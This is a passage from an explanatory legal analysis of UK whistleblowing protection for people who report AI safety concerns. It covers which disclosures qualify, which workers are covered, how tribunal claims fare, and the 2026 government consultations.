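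The company might reply that it was keeping dangerous details from criminals. That would justify withholding the instructions the model gave, but not concealing that it gave them. The company would have a better answer if it had fixed the fault and the new version had passed all 50 trials in a second test, because the old results would then be weak evidence about the model on sale. If the employee knew about the second test, she would struggle to show that she reasonably believed the company was hiding a danger.

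### Tests that never happened

Paragraph (f) does not fit well if the manager cancels the nerve agent test before it starts because he is afraid of the result, though the employee may think this is worse than hiding a bad result. The company has no results to conceal, and the absence of a test result does not tend to show a danger.

The answer changes if somebody already has relevant information. For example, a colleague might have tried 20 of the requests informally, seen the model answer three, and been told by the manager not to write anything down. Information does not have to be in a document, so an order to keep quiet about what the colleague saw could be deliberate concealment.

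Without any such information, the employee should look for another category. If a contract or California's SB 53 required the test, she can report that the company has breached a legal obligation. If the company tells customers that it ran the test, she can report a false statement. She may also be able to rely on the danger category, but she will need some evidence about the model, such as its predecessor's test results, because the absence of a test shows only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

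Oddly, this leaves staff with less to disclose at a company that never looks for a danger than at one that looks and hides what it finds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the absence of evidence of safety before release as a separate gap in the UK's arrangements. A law requiring such evidence would also help whistleblowers, because cancelling the test could then breach a legal obligation.

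### Company whistleblowing policies

Some AI companies invite staff to report breaches of safety policy. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, promised an anonymous way to report possible breaches, and protection from retaliation for people who used it. Such promises can encourage staff to report a problem that is not on the statutory list.

Company policies cannot add to the list of qualifying disclosures in section 43B. A company may call every report under its policy a "protected disclosure", but an employment tribunal will still apply section 43B. Suppose an employee reports that the company published a safety report two weeks later than its policy required, and the company demotes her for it. She may have no whistleblowing claim, even though she followed the policy in making the report.

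She may have other claims. If the policy is part of her contract, she can argue that the company has breached it, although employers often state that their policies are not contractual. If the company dismisses her and she qualifies to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, she can argue that it was unreasonable to dismiss her for using its own procedure.

However, a policy can widen the choice of recipients. Section 43C(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* treats a qualifying disclosure to someone other than the employer, such as an external hotline, as a disclosure to the employer if the worker follows a procedure the employer has authorised. The content must still meet the tests in section 43B.

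Suppose the evaluator's company promised not to release any model whose safeguards fail in more than 5% of tests with dangerous requests, then released one that failed in 6%. If she reports only the failure rate and the limit, she has described a broken promise. She would do better to add what the model told users to do and who could get hurt, because the statutory list includes danger to people but not breaches of a company's own limits.

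## Which workers count

A disclosure can meet every test in section 43B and still give the person who made it no claim, because Part IVA protects only a "worker", whose claim is normally against their "employer". This matters in AI because many of the people who see worrying results, such as agency data labellers, freelance testers and evaluators from outside organisations, are not on the AI company's payroll.

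### Employees and other workers

*Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 230* (1996) defines an employee as someone with a contract of employment, meaning a contract of service or an apprenticeship. The contract can be oral, or a tribunal can infer it from how the two sides behave. Every employee is also a worker. The evaluator who reported the 12 failures is presumably an employee of her London company, so she counts as a worker, and her claim would be against that company.

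Someone who is not an employee can still be a worker under section 230(3)(b), which lawyers call "limb (b)". She must meet three conditions:

1. She has a contract with the other party.
2. Under the contract, she undertakes to do the work personally.
3. The other party is not a client or customer of a profession or business that she runs.

The government's guidance *Employment status and employment rights* says this category is for people in dependent working relationships who are not employees. According to Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, typical signs include irregular hours and little obligation to be available for work.

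A contract that calls a tester an "independent consultant" does not determine her status. Lewis Silkin's *Employment status* points out that the parties may be mistaken about their own relationship.

She fails the second condition if she has a genuine and unrestricted right to send someone else to do the work. A limited right is less likely to disqualify her. In *Pimlico Plumbers v Smith* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a plumber was a worker even though he could pass jobs on, because he could pass them only to the firm's other plumbers. A model tester who may hand work only to a colleague the lab has already vetted is in much the same position.

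The leading case on the third condition is the Supreme Court's *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof* (2014). Krista Bates van Winkelhof was a solicitor and a partner in Clyde & Co, a limited liability partnership, and worked mainly in Tanzania. In November 2010 she reported that the managing partner of a Tanzanian law firm that Clyde & Co worked with had admitted paying bribes. Clyde & Co expelled her two months later. When she brought a whistleblowing claim, Clyde & Co argued that a partner could not be a worker.

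Lady Hale disagreed. She distinguished self-employed people who run their own business and have clients from those who provide services as part of somebody else's business. Bates van Winkelhof could not offer her services to anyone else and was an integral part of the firm, so the firm was not her client. Lady Hale also held that a worker does not have to be subordinate, although subordination can help show that someone is a worker.

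Well-paid specialists with a lot of freedom can therefore be workers, and so can people with other sources of income. In 2012 the Court of Appeal found that a family doctor was a worker of the private clinic where he also did hair transplants. A partner in a firm that audits AI models could rely on *Clyde* directly if the firm is a limited liability partnership. Her position would be less certain in a traditional partnership, which in England is not legally separate from its partners.

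### The extended definition

Section 43K, in *Employment Rights Act 1996, Part IVA* (1996), adds several groups for whistleblowing purposes only. Some work in the NHS, such as certain self-employed doctors and student nurses. The group that matters most in AI consists of people who reach an organisation through a third party. Under section 43K(1)(a), an individual is a worker if:

1. she works or worked for somebody, such as an AI company;
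2. a third person, such as an agency, introduced or supplied her to do that work; and
3. in practice, the terms of her engagement were substantially set not by her but by the organisation she works for, the third person or both.

For whistleblowing purposes, her employer is whoever substantially set those terms. She does not have to show that she undertook to do the work personally or that the organisation was not her client. Instead, the third condition excludes people who are really in business for themselves.

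Section 43K also covers two groups who may work in AI. The first is people who contract to do work for a business at a place it does not control, such as their own homes. They must meet the ordinary tests for a worker, except that they need not do the work personally. The second is people on work experience or in training for employment, except on courses that a university or other educational establishment runs itself.

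### Working through a company of one's own

Many engineers and consultants supply their services through a company they set up and wholly own. On paper, the client hires the company, not the person. The Employment Appeal Tribunal considered such an arrangement in *Croke v Hydro Aluminium Worcester Ltd* (2007).

Mr Croke was an engineer and the sole director of a company, Amerstar. In 2003 Hydro, a manufacturer, asked a recruitment agency to find five engineers. The agency sent Hydro Croke's CV, and Hydro interviewed him and offered him work. The agency then signed one contract with Amerstar and another with Hydro, so Croke himself had no contract with Hydro. After he raised a concern that Hydro was failing to meet a legal obligation to Aston Martin, Hydro ended the arrangement with 14 days' notice.

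The employment tribunal rejected his claim because it found that the agency had supplied Amerstar, not Croke. It noted that he had chosen to use a company and had gained tax benefits from doing so. Mr Justice Wilkie overturned this decision. He said that Parliament had passed the legislation to protect whistleblowers, so tribunals should read it as giving protection where they properly can. He held that the agency had introduced Croke personally, because Hydro had considered his CV and interviewed him. It had also supplied him, because he was the consultant named in the contract and did the work.

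Amerstar had the right to send somebody else, but only if the agency and Hydro were reasonably satisfied with the replacement, and it had never used that right.

*Croke* did not have to decide who had set the terms, because Hydro had not challenged the tribunal's finding on that point. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had to decide the question in *Keppel Seghers UK Ltd v Mr M Hinds* (2014). Mr Hinds was a health and safety adviser on construction sites who worked through his own company because his industry required it. An agency found him work with Keppel Seghers, which was building an energy plant. Keppel Seghers argued that he had set his own terms, since he was the only director of the company that engaged him. His written contracts also said that he would not be under anybody's supervision or control.

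Judge Eady upheld the employment tribunal's finding that Keppel Seghers had in practice set the terms of Hinds's work. It wrote the job specification, interviewed him, decided whether his hours could change and required him to report to one of its managers. He often worked alone, but many professional employees do too.

These decisions don't protect everyone who works through a company. Hinds had little say in how he worked, but a well-known safety researcher might choose her own daily rate, methods and working days. If she substantially sets her own terms, she falls outside section 43K(1)(a).

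### Having two employers

For some time it was unclear whether an agency worker who was employed by the agency could also claim against the organisation where she worked, because section 43K covers an individual "who is not a worker as defined by section 230(3)".

Employment Cases Update's *Day v Health Education England & Ors* (2017) reports the Court of Appeal's decision on whether a worker employed by one body can bring a whistleblowing claim against another. Dr Chris Day, a junior doctor, raised concerns about staffing at a London hospital. An NHS trust employed him, but Health Education England ran his training and had placed him there. He alleged that Health Education England had treated him badly because he raised the concerns. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had held that he could not claim against Health Education England because he was already a worker of the trust.

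Lord Justice Elias rejected a literal reading of the words, because under it an agency worker would lose her protection by taking an evening job in a restaurant. He held that section 43K prevents a person from using the extended definition only against an organisation whose worker she already is. Dr Day could therefore use it against Health Education England, since a right to sue the trust was no help if Health Education England had punished him.

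Elias added three points that affect anyone with a similar arrangement:

- Two organisations can both substantially set a person's terms, in which case both are her employers. A tribunal should not look for the one that played the greater part.
- Someone who substantially sets her own terms is outside section 43K(1)(a), even if others substantially set them too.
- The tribunal should take a broad view of what happened in practice, and need not limit itself to terms in a contract.

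He left a new tribunal to decide whether Health Education England had set Dr Day's terms to a substantial extent. The case settled in 2018.

Elias agreed with a 2016 appeal decision by Mrs Justice Simler, who held that a forensic nurse, Ms McTigue, could claim against an NHS trust even though a company called Tascor employed her. Ms McTigue examined victims of sexual assault at a centre in Bristol that the trust hosted. Simler reasoned that people who work alongside an agency worker are in a position to mistreat her, and that the agency might be insolvent by the time she claims.

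The ruling in *Day* may also help ordinary staff of an international AI company. Suppose a London subsidiary employs a tester who spends her days on projects for the American parent, which decides her pay and can cut off her access to its models. She could argue that the subsidiary has supplied her to the parent and that both are her employers. Parliament designed the provision mainly for agencies, but Elias said it is not limited to them.

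In *Sharpe v Bishop of Worcester* (2015), a case about a clergyman, the Court of Appeal held that section 43K requires some kind of contract with the supposed employer. The decision in *Keppel Seghers* a year earlier was the opposite, but it relied on an earlier ruling in *Sharpe* that the Court of Appeal then overturned. Yet Croke had no contract with Hydro, and Elias cited his case in *Day* without criticism. Nobody in *Day* challenged the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Sharpe*, so the court did not resolve the tension between that ruling and Croke's case.

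A chain of contracts leading to the organisation is probably enough. Otherwise section 43K(1)(a) would not protect many of the agency workers it was written for, who rarely have a contract with the organisation where they work. A person placed in an AI company by an agency or nonprofit would still be safer if she had signed an agreement directly with the company.

### Judges, trustees and job applicants

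Some people work without a contract. Claire Gilham, a district judge, complained about the effects of budget cuts on the courts, including heavy workloads and a lack of secure courtrooms. She said colleagues then bullied and undermined her. In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), the Supreme Court agreed that she had no contract, because a judge holds an office whose terms come mostly from statute. She was therefore not a worker on the ordinary reading of section 230.

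She won by relying on human rights law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights, including on the basis of a person's status. The court held that judges' occupational status left them with less protection than other people who report wrongdoing at work, and that the government had offered no good reason for the difference. It therefore read the Act as covering judges, as the Human Rights Act 1998 allows.

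Dr Nigel MacLennan tried to extend this argument to charity trustees. He was president-elect of the British Psychological Society and an unpaid member of its board, and the society expelled him after he raised concerns about how it was run. An employment tribunal decided that he was not a worker. In *MacLennan v British Psychological Society* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal had not dealt properly with the human rights argument and told it to reconsider the case. Judge Tayler thought there was a strong argument that being a trustee is similar to having an occupation. Relevant factors included the trustee's responsibilities, how likely he was to discover wrongdoing and how badly retaliation could hurt him.

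The decision did not establish that all trustees are workers, let alone all volunteers. A member of the public who tests a chatbot in her spare time and posts the results online has no role in the company comparable to a judge's or a trustee's.

The argument failed for job applicants in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025). Ms Sullivan applied unsuccessfully for two finance jobs at the council, then complained about her interviews and alleged that one of the interviewers had committed financial wrongdoing in connection with a charity. The council refused to let her take the complaint to the last stage of its procedure. The Court of Appeal held that she could not claim, because an outside applicant's position is not comparable to that of someone who already works for the organisation.

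Parliament has given separate protection to applicants for NHS jobs, but not to applicants to AI companies. If a researcher tells her interviewers that the lab's published safety tests contain a serious error and loses the job offer for saying so, she has no claim under Part IVA.

### Six people who might see a dangerous result

Suppose an agency sends a data labeller to an AI company's London office to label violent images. He complains that the work is making the labellers ill, and the company tells the agency not to send him back. He has a contract with the agency and does the work himself, so he is probably its worker under limb (b). He has no contract with the AI company, but because the agency supplied him to it, both may be his employers under section 43K if the agency sets his pay and the company sets his shifts and targets. His claim would be against the company for sending him away,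 and also against the agency if it then refused him other work because of his complaint.

The answer changes if he labels images at home for an online platform that sells the finished labels to AI companies. He will struggle to claim against those companies, because the platform supplies them with data rather than workers, but he can probably claim against the platform. Even if he is free to pass tasks to his brother, the provision on work done away from the employer's premises may cover him, provided he isn't running his own labelling business. Many data labellers live abroad, however, and the Act does not normally protect someone who works entirely in Kenya or the Philippines.

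**A freelance tester with her own company** can claim against the lab if an agency introduced her to it, unless she substantially set her own terms. Her position is then similar to that of Croke and Hinds.

The law is less clear if her company deals with the lab directly. Section 43K requires a "third person" to have introduced or supplied her. In law, her company is a separate person, so she could argue that it supplied her. The lab would reply that she introduced herself. Lawyers for both Croke and Hinds suggested that the claimant's own company could count as the third person, but neither decision depended on that point.

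A contractor has a simpler case if she signed her contract with an AI lab in her own name, because she could then be a limb (b) worker as long as the lab is not her client. If she tests models for six companies a year, advertises her services and quotes a price for each project, the lab is probably her client and she has no claim. If she spends four days a week on the lab's safety team and has to ask its manager for time off, she is probably a worker, even if she has a small client elsewhere.

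In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for staff of outside organisations to work inside the companies and assess their models. Suppose a British nonprofit employs an evaluator and places her in a London lab. She finds that a model's safeguards fail and reports this to the nonprofit and the lab, and the lab cancels her access.

She can claim against the nonprofit if it punishes her, because she is its employee. Her claim against the lab would depend on section 43K. The lab might argue that she never worked "for" it, just as a food inspector does not work for the restaurants she inspects. She would answer that the lab invited her in and uses her findings to decide when to release its models. Her answer would be stronger if the lab also paid the nonprofit for her time.

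She would also have to show that the lab substantially set her terms. The nonprofit decides her salary and holidays, but the lab may decide which models she can test, what she can publish and when she has to leave. A tribunal could treat these as terms of her engagement or merely as conditions of entry. The more freedom the nonprofit secures for its evaluators, the harder it is for them to show that the lab is their employer.

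Ms McTigue's case is the closest comparison. The Employment Tribunals' *Ms M McTigue v University Hospitals Bristol NHS Foundation Trust* records that Tascor paid her and the trust had no management control over her. But the trust had given her an "honorary contract" to work on its premises, which, according to the National Law Review, covered her standards of behaviour and required her to follow certain policies. By the full hearing in 2017, the trust accepted that she was entitled to claim against it. Because this was a concession rather than a ruling, a lab could still contest the point. An evaluator who has signed a lab's code of conduct and confidentiality agreement can at least show some contract with the lab.

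McTigue still lost her claim. The police, who paid for Tascor's services, had removed her from the work, and the tribunal found that the officer responsible had decided independently and for other reasons. It also found that the centre's manager had not known about matters that McTigue raised only with Tascor. An embedded evaluator should therefore raise her concern directly with the lab, or she may be unable to prove that the lab acted because of it. If the lab is not her employer, she can still make a protected disclosure to it about its own conduct, but she will have no claim if it then retaliates.

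Calling a research fellow's money a stipend (a payment to support research or training) doesn't prevent her from being a worker. If she has agreed to spend six months on the lab's experiments in return for the stipend, she may be a limb (b) worker or even an employee.

If she is neither, she can try section 43K(1)(d), which covers work experience that forms part of a training programme. Many AI safety fellowships, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers, should fit this. Her claim would be against whoever provides the experience or training, which may be the charity that runs the fellowship, the lab where she works, or both if they provide different parts.

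A doctoral student whose university provides her training on its own course falls within the exception and must qualify as a worker on another basis. If a lab gives her a three-month placement, she can argue that the lab is providing the work experience and is not an educational establishment. Someone who only receives a grant to study a topic of her choice at home is probably not a worker.

A **non-executive director** is a board member who does not manage the company from day to day. Holding the office alone does not make her a worker, because she needs a contract to do work personally. Her letter of appointment may be such a contract if it promises her a fee for, say, 20 days a year of meetings and preparation. Under *Clyde*, her seniority should not count against her. Even if she sits on eight boards, the company would have difficulty arguing that it is her client, because a director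 helps to run the company's own business. Her claim would be against the company.

If an investment fund employs someone and puts her on a company's board, she might rely on section 43K and argue that the fund supplied her to the company. An unpaid trustee of a nonprofit AI lab would have to use the human rights argument from *MacLennan*.

**Former employees** count because the ordinary definition of a worker includes somebody who "worked under" a contract that has ended. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that they are protected against retaliation after they leave, such as a refusal to give a reference. The Employment Appeal Tribunal decided in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that the disclosure can also come after they leave. A researcher who leaves a lab in March and warns it in May that one of its models is dangerous can therefore claim against the lab if it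 retaliates in June. Section 43J's ban on gagging terms also applies to her leaving agreement.

She has less protection from other companies. *Sullivan* suggests that she cannot claim against a second lab that refuses to hire her because it has heard she is a whistleblower. She can claim if the lab hires her and then punishes her for the old disclosure. In *BP v Elstone* (2010), the appeal tribunal allowed a consultant to claim against BP over disclosures he had made while working for another company.

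### The employment status consultation

On 14 October 2026 the government began consulting on changes to the definition of a worker. It proposes putting less weight on personal service and creating a presumption that a person is a worker. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, the same day as the separate one on whistleblowing law, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026).

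In the law firm Osborne Clarke's account of how this might work, a tribunal would ask whether an individual personally provides services "and/or" is under a significant level of direction or control. Someone under enough control could then be a worker despite having a valid right to send a substitute. The business would have to prove that the individual is not a worker, whereas now the individual has to prove that they are. People who genuinely run their own businesses could remain self-employed, and no one would be presumed to be an employee.

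These proposals concern limb (b), so they would most help people who have a contract with the organisation they want to sue. The table assumes the government adopts them unchanged.

| Person | Likely claim today | Probable effect of the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Agency data labeller | Against the agency, the AI company or both | He could establish his status against the agency more easily, even with a right to send a substitute. |
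| Freelance tester | Against the lab, if it is not her client and she has not set her own terms | If she signed the contract herself, the lab would have to prove that it was her client. If her company signed it, little would change. |
| Evaluator from a nonprofit | Against the nonprofit, and perhaps the lab | Almost none, since she is already an employee of the nonprofit and needs section 43K against the lab. |
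| Research fellow | Against whoever employs or trains her | The presumption would help if she had a contract to do research for the lab. |
| Non-executive director | Against the company | The presumption might help if she had a letter of appointment. |
| Former employee | Against her old employer | None. |

The presumption would make the biggest difference to people with little money for lawyers. A labeller who earns £12.80 an hour may not be able to afford a two-day hearing about his status before a tribunal looks at what he disclosed. If the company had to prove that he wasn't a worker, it might be more willing to concede that he was.

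The government is also considering protection for self-employed people who respond to serious and imminent danger in the workplace. It could cover a freelance tester if a lab's robot nearly crushed her, but probably not if she warned that a model would help strangers make poison at home. Osborne Clarke says the timing of any changes is unconfirmed.

Outside evaluators need a different reform. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide for American legislators, recommends protecting third-party organisations that assess critical risks, and their employees. In Britain, ministers could do part of this without a new Act, because section 43K(4) allows the Secretary of State to add groups to the extended definition of "worker" by order. Such an order could name individuals who evaluate AI models on another company's premises and say which company counts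 as their employer.

An order could not protect the organisation that sends the workers, because the power to make one covers only individuals. If a lab cancelled a nonprofit's contract in retaliation for a critical report, the nonprofit would have no claim under Part IVA. Ganz and Koch would have the law protect "persons", a term that can include organisations, but in Britain only Parliament could make that change.

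## How these tests fare in employment tribunals

The fullest recent study of how Part IVA works in practice is *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), which the Department for Business and Trade commissioned from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. The researchers read 67 publications, interviewed 35 people (14 whistleblowers, 8 employers and 13 prescribed persons) and held six focus groups. They did most of this work in the last four months of 2023. One focus group consisted of lawyers, one of whom also sits as an employment judge. The researchers also analysed tribunal statistics and the annual reports of prescribed persons.

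Participants often found the Act's key terms subjective, vague, inconsistent and narrow. Prescribed persons said that "public interest" is hard to understand and explain. One employer found it hard to apply in a private company, where the same misconduct might be a matter of public interest if a senior manager was responsible but not if a junior employee was. The main complaint about "worker" was that it excludes people such as volunteers, trustees and suppliers, although many employers want to hear their concerns.

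Most of the criticism of "reasonable belief" came from the publications. One called the test too subjective and vague, and others pointed out that workers may lack the information or expertise to form a reasonable belief. But any test of reasonableness is somewhat vague. A rule that protected only workers who turned out to be right would be clearer but protect fewer people.

Grant Thornton did not review the case law, so its study cannot show how much of this confusion comes from the law and how much from misunderstanding it. The firm writes that a worker must reasonably believe her information is true, but under *Soh* she need only believe that it tends to show something on the list. On other points the law itself is uncertain. Some of the publications list non-executive directors among people the Act probably does not protect, yet one of the whistleblowers was able to bring a claim as a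 non-executive director.

The choice of interviewees also limits the findings. The whistleblowers volunteered or came through whistleblowing organisations, so the study probably missed many people whose employers had listened and fixed the problem. Grant Thornton acknowledges that its findings come largely from negative experiences, and it gives no overall verdict on the law. It recruited some of the employers from its own clients. Only two people came to the employers' focus group, and too few trade unionists responded to hold one for them.

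The study is an even weaker guide to AI companies. Grant Thornton mainly chose the prescribed persons who received the most disclosures, then looked for whistleblowers and employers in the same sectors. Public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96% of the qualifying disclosures in prescribed persons' annual reports, and technology has no prescribed person of its own.

### How often claims succeed

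In *'Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing'* (2023), the barrister Joseph England estimates from official statistics that about two thirds of whistleblowing claims settle and about a quarter of those that reach trial succeed. The common claim that only 3% succeed at a hearing is misleading, because the 3% is a share of all claims, including those that never reach a hearing. If roughly 12% of claims go to trial and a quarter of those succeed, then 3% of all claims succeed at trial.

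Acas arranges settlements in about a third of all claims. England's estimate that two thirds settle also assumes that most people who withdraw a claim have settled. Some may have given up instead, since whistleblowers told Grant Thornton that they found the process draining and lacked the money, time and knowledge for it.

A settlement does not show that a disclosure qualified. An employer may settle because a hearing would cost more or be embarrassing. An AI company that expects a tribunal to rule that paragraph (d) covers its model also has a reason to settle first. The strongest claims about AI may therefore be the least likely to produce a judgment that other workers can read.

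A worker can pass every test in section 43B and still lose because her employer acted for a reason other than her disclosure, so the statistics do not show that three quarters of the disclosures in contested cases fail to qualify.

Official figures also have gaps. Tribunals moved to a new case management system in spring 2021, so there is no full data for 2021/22, and Grant Thornton ended its analysis of outcomes in March 2021.

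### Which test defeats claimants

The statistics show how claims end but not which test a claimant failed. Grant Thornton tried to find out by using a generative AI model to extract the grounds of each claim, the outcome and the tribunal's reasons from 6,784 documents from whistleblowing cases between February 2017 and March 2023. The researchers checked the model's answers against their own reading of 25 cases. The model still made too many mistakes after they reworded their prompts, so they published none of its results. AI models have improved greatly since then, and a second attempt would probably work.

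The leading cases show that a claim can fail on any of the tests. Ms Kilraine's letter contained too few facts, Dr Korashi's belief was unreasonable, Mr Ibrahim did not believe that his disclosure was in the public interest, and Ms Sullivan was not a worker. But these cases are a poor guide to how often claims fail on each test, because people can appeal only on points of law.

In *Mr Caspar Sayany v Kensa Contracting Limited*, the employment tribunal dismissed Mr Sayany's whistleblowing complaints at a preliminary hearing. He had relied on nine disclosures and withdrawn one, and the tribunal decided that he had not shown that any of the other eight qualified. His other claims could continue. He had a lay representative, and the company had a barrister.

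Even lenient tests are hard to pass in combination. If a worker had a 90% chance of passing each of Judge Auerbach's five questions, and the answers were independent, she would have a 59% chance of passing all five. In practice her chance would be higher because the answers are not independent, since a clear message with good figures helps with most of the questions.

Many claimants argue these points without a lawyer. The charity Public Concern at Work, now called Protect, reviewed tribunal judgments from 2011 to 2013 and found that 53% of claimants had no lawyer, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Public Concern at Work reports suggests the odds may be stacked against*. Claimants were also four times as likely as employers to have to pay some of the other side's costs. These figures are old, and the ratio does not show how often tribunals order anyone to pay costs.

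*Whistleblowing with Discrimination at Employment Tribunal*, a University of Greenwich report, found that whistleblowing and discrimination claims both succeed less often when a worker brings them together. The report suggests that a lack of legal representation is a large part of the reason, because people who bring both are more likely to represent themselves. The finding does not mean that a worker with good evidence for both claims should drop one. The DeepMind engineer has brought both, but he has Foxglove's support, so he may be better placed than most.

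### The rise in claims

Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, describes a "massive rise" in whistleblowing claims at employment tribunals. Experts gave him three possible explanations:

- Reporting channels and legal protection are working, so more people speak up.
- Companies are badly run, so there is more to report.
- AI helps people to write complaints faster.

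Matt Wishart, an employment lawyer quoted in Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims zero success*, thinks another explanation is that more people are labelling their claims as whistleblowing, often because they misunderstand a technical test.

The first explanation is not convincing by itself. If reporting channels worked well, employers would deal with more concerns and punish fewer of the people who raised them, so fewer people would need a tribunal.

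Some evidence supports the AI explanation. Grant Thornton's *Responding to whistleblowers in 2026* describes clients receiving more internal reports, many from people who used generative AI. These reports are often clearer, but also longer, and they raise more concerns. However, they went to employers and may not lead to tribunal claims.

Wishart's explanation is plausible because employees have an incentive to present a dispute as whistleblowing. They have normally needed two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, but a whistleblowing claim requires no minimum service. If he is right, the share of whistleblowing claims that succeed at trial should fall as the number of claims rises. If most of the new claims come from people with real concerns and better-written complaints, that share should hold steady.

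An AI tool can also harm a good claim. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to draft her claim form, and it adds that she believed the release breached a product safety regulation. If she had never heard of the regulation when she spoke to her manager, the company's barrister will quickly find that out, and the tribunal may doubt the rest of her evidence.

### Finding out afterwards

A worker cannot ask a tribunal in advance whether her disclosure will qualify. It will decide only if her employer punishes her, she brings a claim and the two sides do not settle. Mr Ibrahim was still waiting for a final answer eight years after he spoke up.

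Grant Thornton found that some employers' policies invite a wider range of concerns than the Act protects, which may mislead workers into expecting protection they do not have.

The evaluator now has longer to get advice before she claims. According to Osborne Clarke, the time limit for most tribunal claims has risen from three months to six for acts on or after 1 October 2026. If her company took her off the team on 10 December 2026, she would have until 9 June 2027, rather than 9 March, to contact Acas, which is normally the first step.

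The evaluator's case would go to people who know employment law and workplaces but probably not AI. The employment tribunal in *Bibescu* had a judge and two lay members. To assess her belief, a tribunal like that might have to learn how testers choose dangerous requests, whether 200 requests are enough and what a novice could do with the model's answers.

A tribunal would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous, but it might mistakenly do so. The tribunal in *Bibescu* made that kind of mistake on a much simpler subject than an AI model's safeguards.

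The company would also find it easier than the evaluator to explain the technology. It employs specialists who can give evidence, and it holds the test logs. The evaluator might have to pay for an expert, and her colleagues might not want to testify against their employer. A tribunal can order the company to hand over relevant documents, but she would need to know what to ask for.

A tester can make the tribunal's task easier by writing her original warning in plain English. "Attack success rate on the bio set is 6%" may be clear to her manager, but a judge who reads it two years later will need a witness to explain it.

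A worker who loses should be able to find out why. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's summary of *Bibescu*, Lord Fairley observed that a judgment should deal with every complaint and record the conclusions of all the panel's members. In a technical case, this would help show whether the panel disbelieved the worker or misunderstood her figures. She could not appeal just because she disagreed with the panel's view of the facts, but she could if it had applied the wrong legal test.

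### The October 2026 consultation

According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the government announced in April 2026 that it would consult on whistleblowing law that summer. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the consultation on 12 October, and people can respond until 8 January 2027.

Osborne Clarke reports that the government is considering clarifying whether the existing categories adequately cover AI risks and corruption. Sexual harassment became a separate category even though the old ones arguably covered it, so a company would have a weak argument if it claimed that the government's review shows paragraph (d) doesn't already cover dangerous AI models.

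Guidance clarifying the law would reassure workers but would not bind tribunals. If Parliament amended paragraph (d) to expressly cover exposing people to a real risk, for example, a tester would no longer have to worry that a tribunal might require her to show that an injury was probable.

The government is considering clearer guidance on the public interest test but does not propose to remove it. Grant Thornton's study found some support, both among people and in publications, for going further by abolishing the test or issuing a statutory code of practice. Clearer guidance would most help workers with a personal stake in what they report, such as a safety researcher who complains that her team has too little computing power.

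The consultation also considers protecting more groups of people, while a separate one covers the ordinary definition of a worker. Grant Thornton's *Appendices A to K* include some suggestions to extend protection to people outside the organisation and another to limit any extension. For AI, it matters whether the new groups include outside evaluators, whose claims against the companies they assess are currently uncertain.

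Osborne Clarke describes three other proposals that could affect AI workers:

- **Reports to regulators:** A worker who goes to a prescribed person would no longer need a reasonable belief that her information is substantially true. This would help a tester whose results are worrying but uncertain, provided that she can find a regulator that covers her subject.
- **Duty to follow up:** Public employers, and private ones with 50 or more employees, might have to maintain whistleblowing procedures and take reasonable steps to assess each disclosure. The evaluator's company, if it was large enough, would have had to consider the 12 failures, but it could still have released the model. Many small AI start-ups and nonprofits would be exempt.
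- **Interim relief:** Employees who say that their employer dismissed them for whistleblowing would have 14 days instead of seven to apply for a temporary order. The evaluator could not use this, because she still has her job.

The government expects to respond in 2027 and has set no date for any change in the law.
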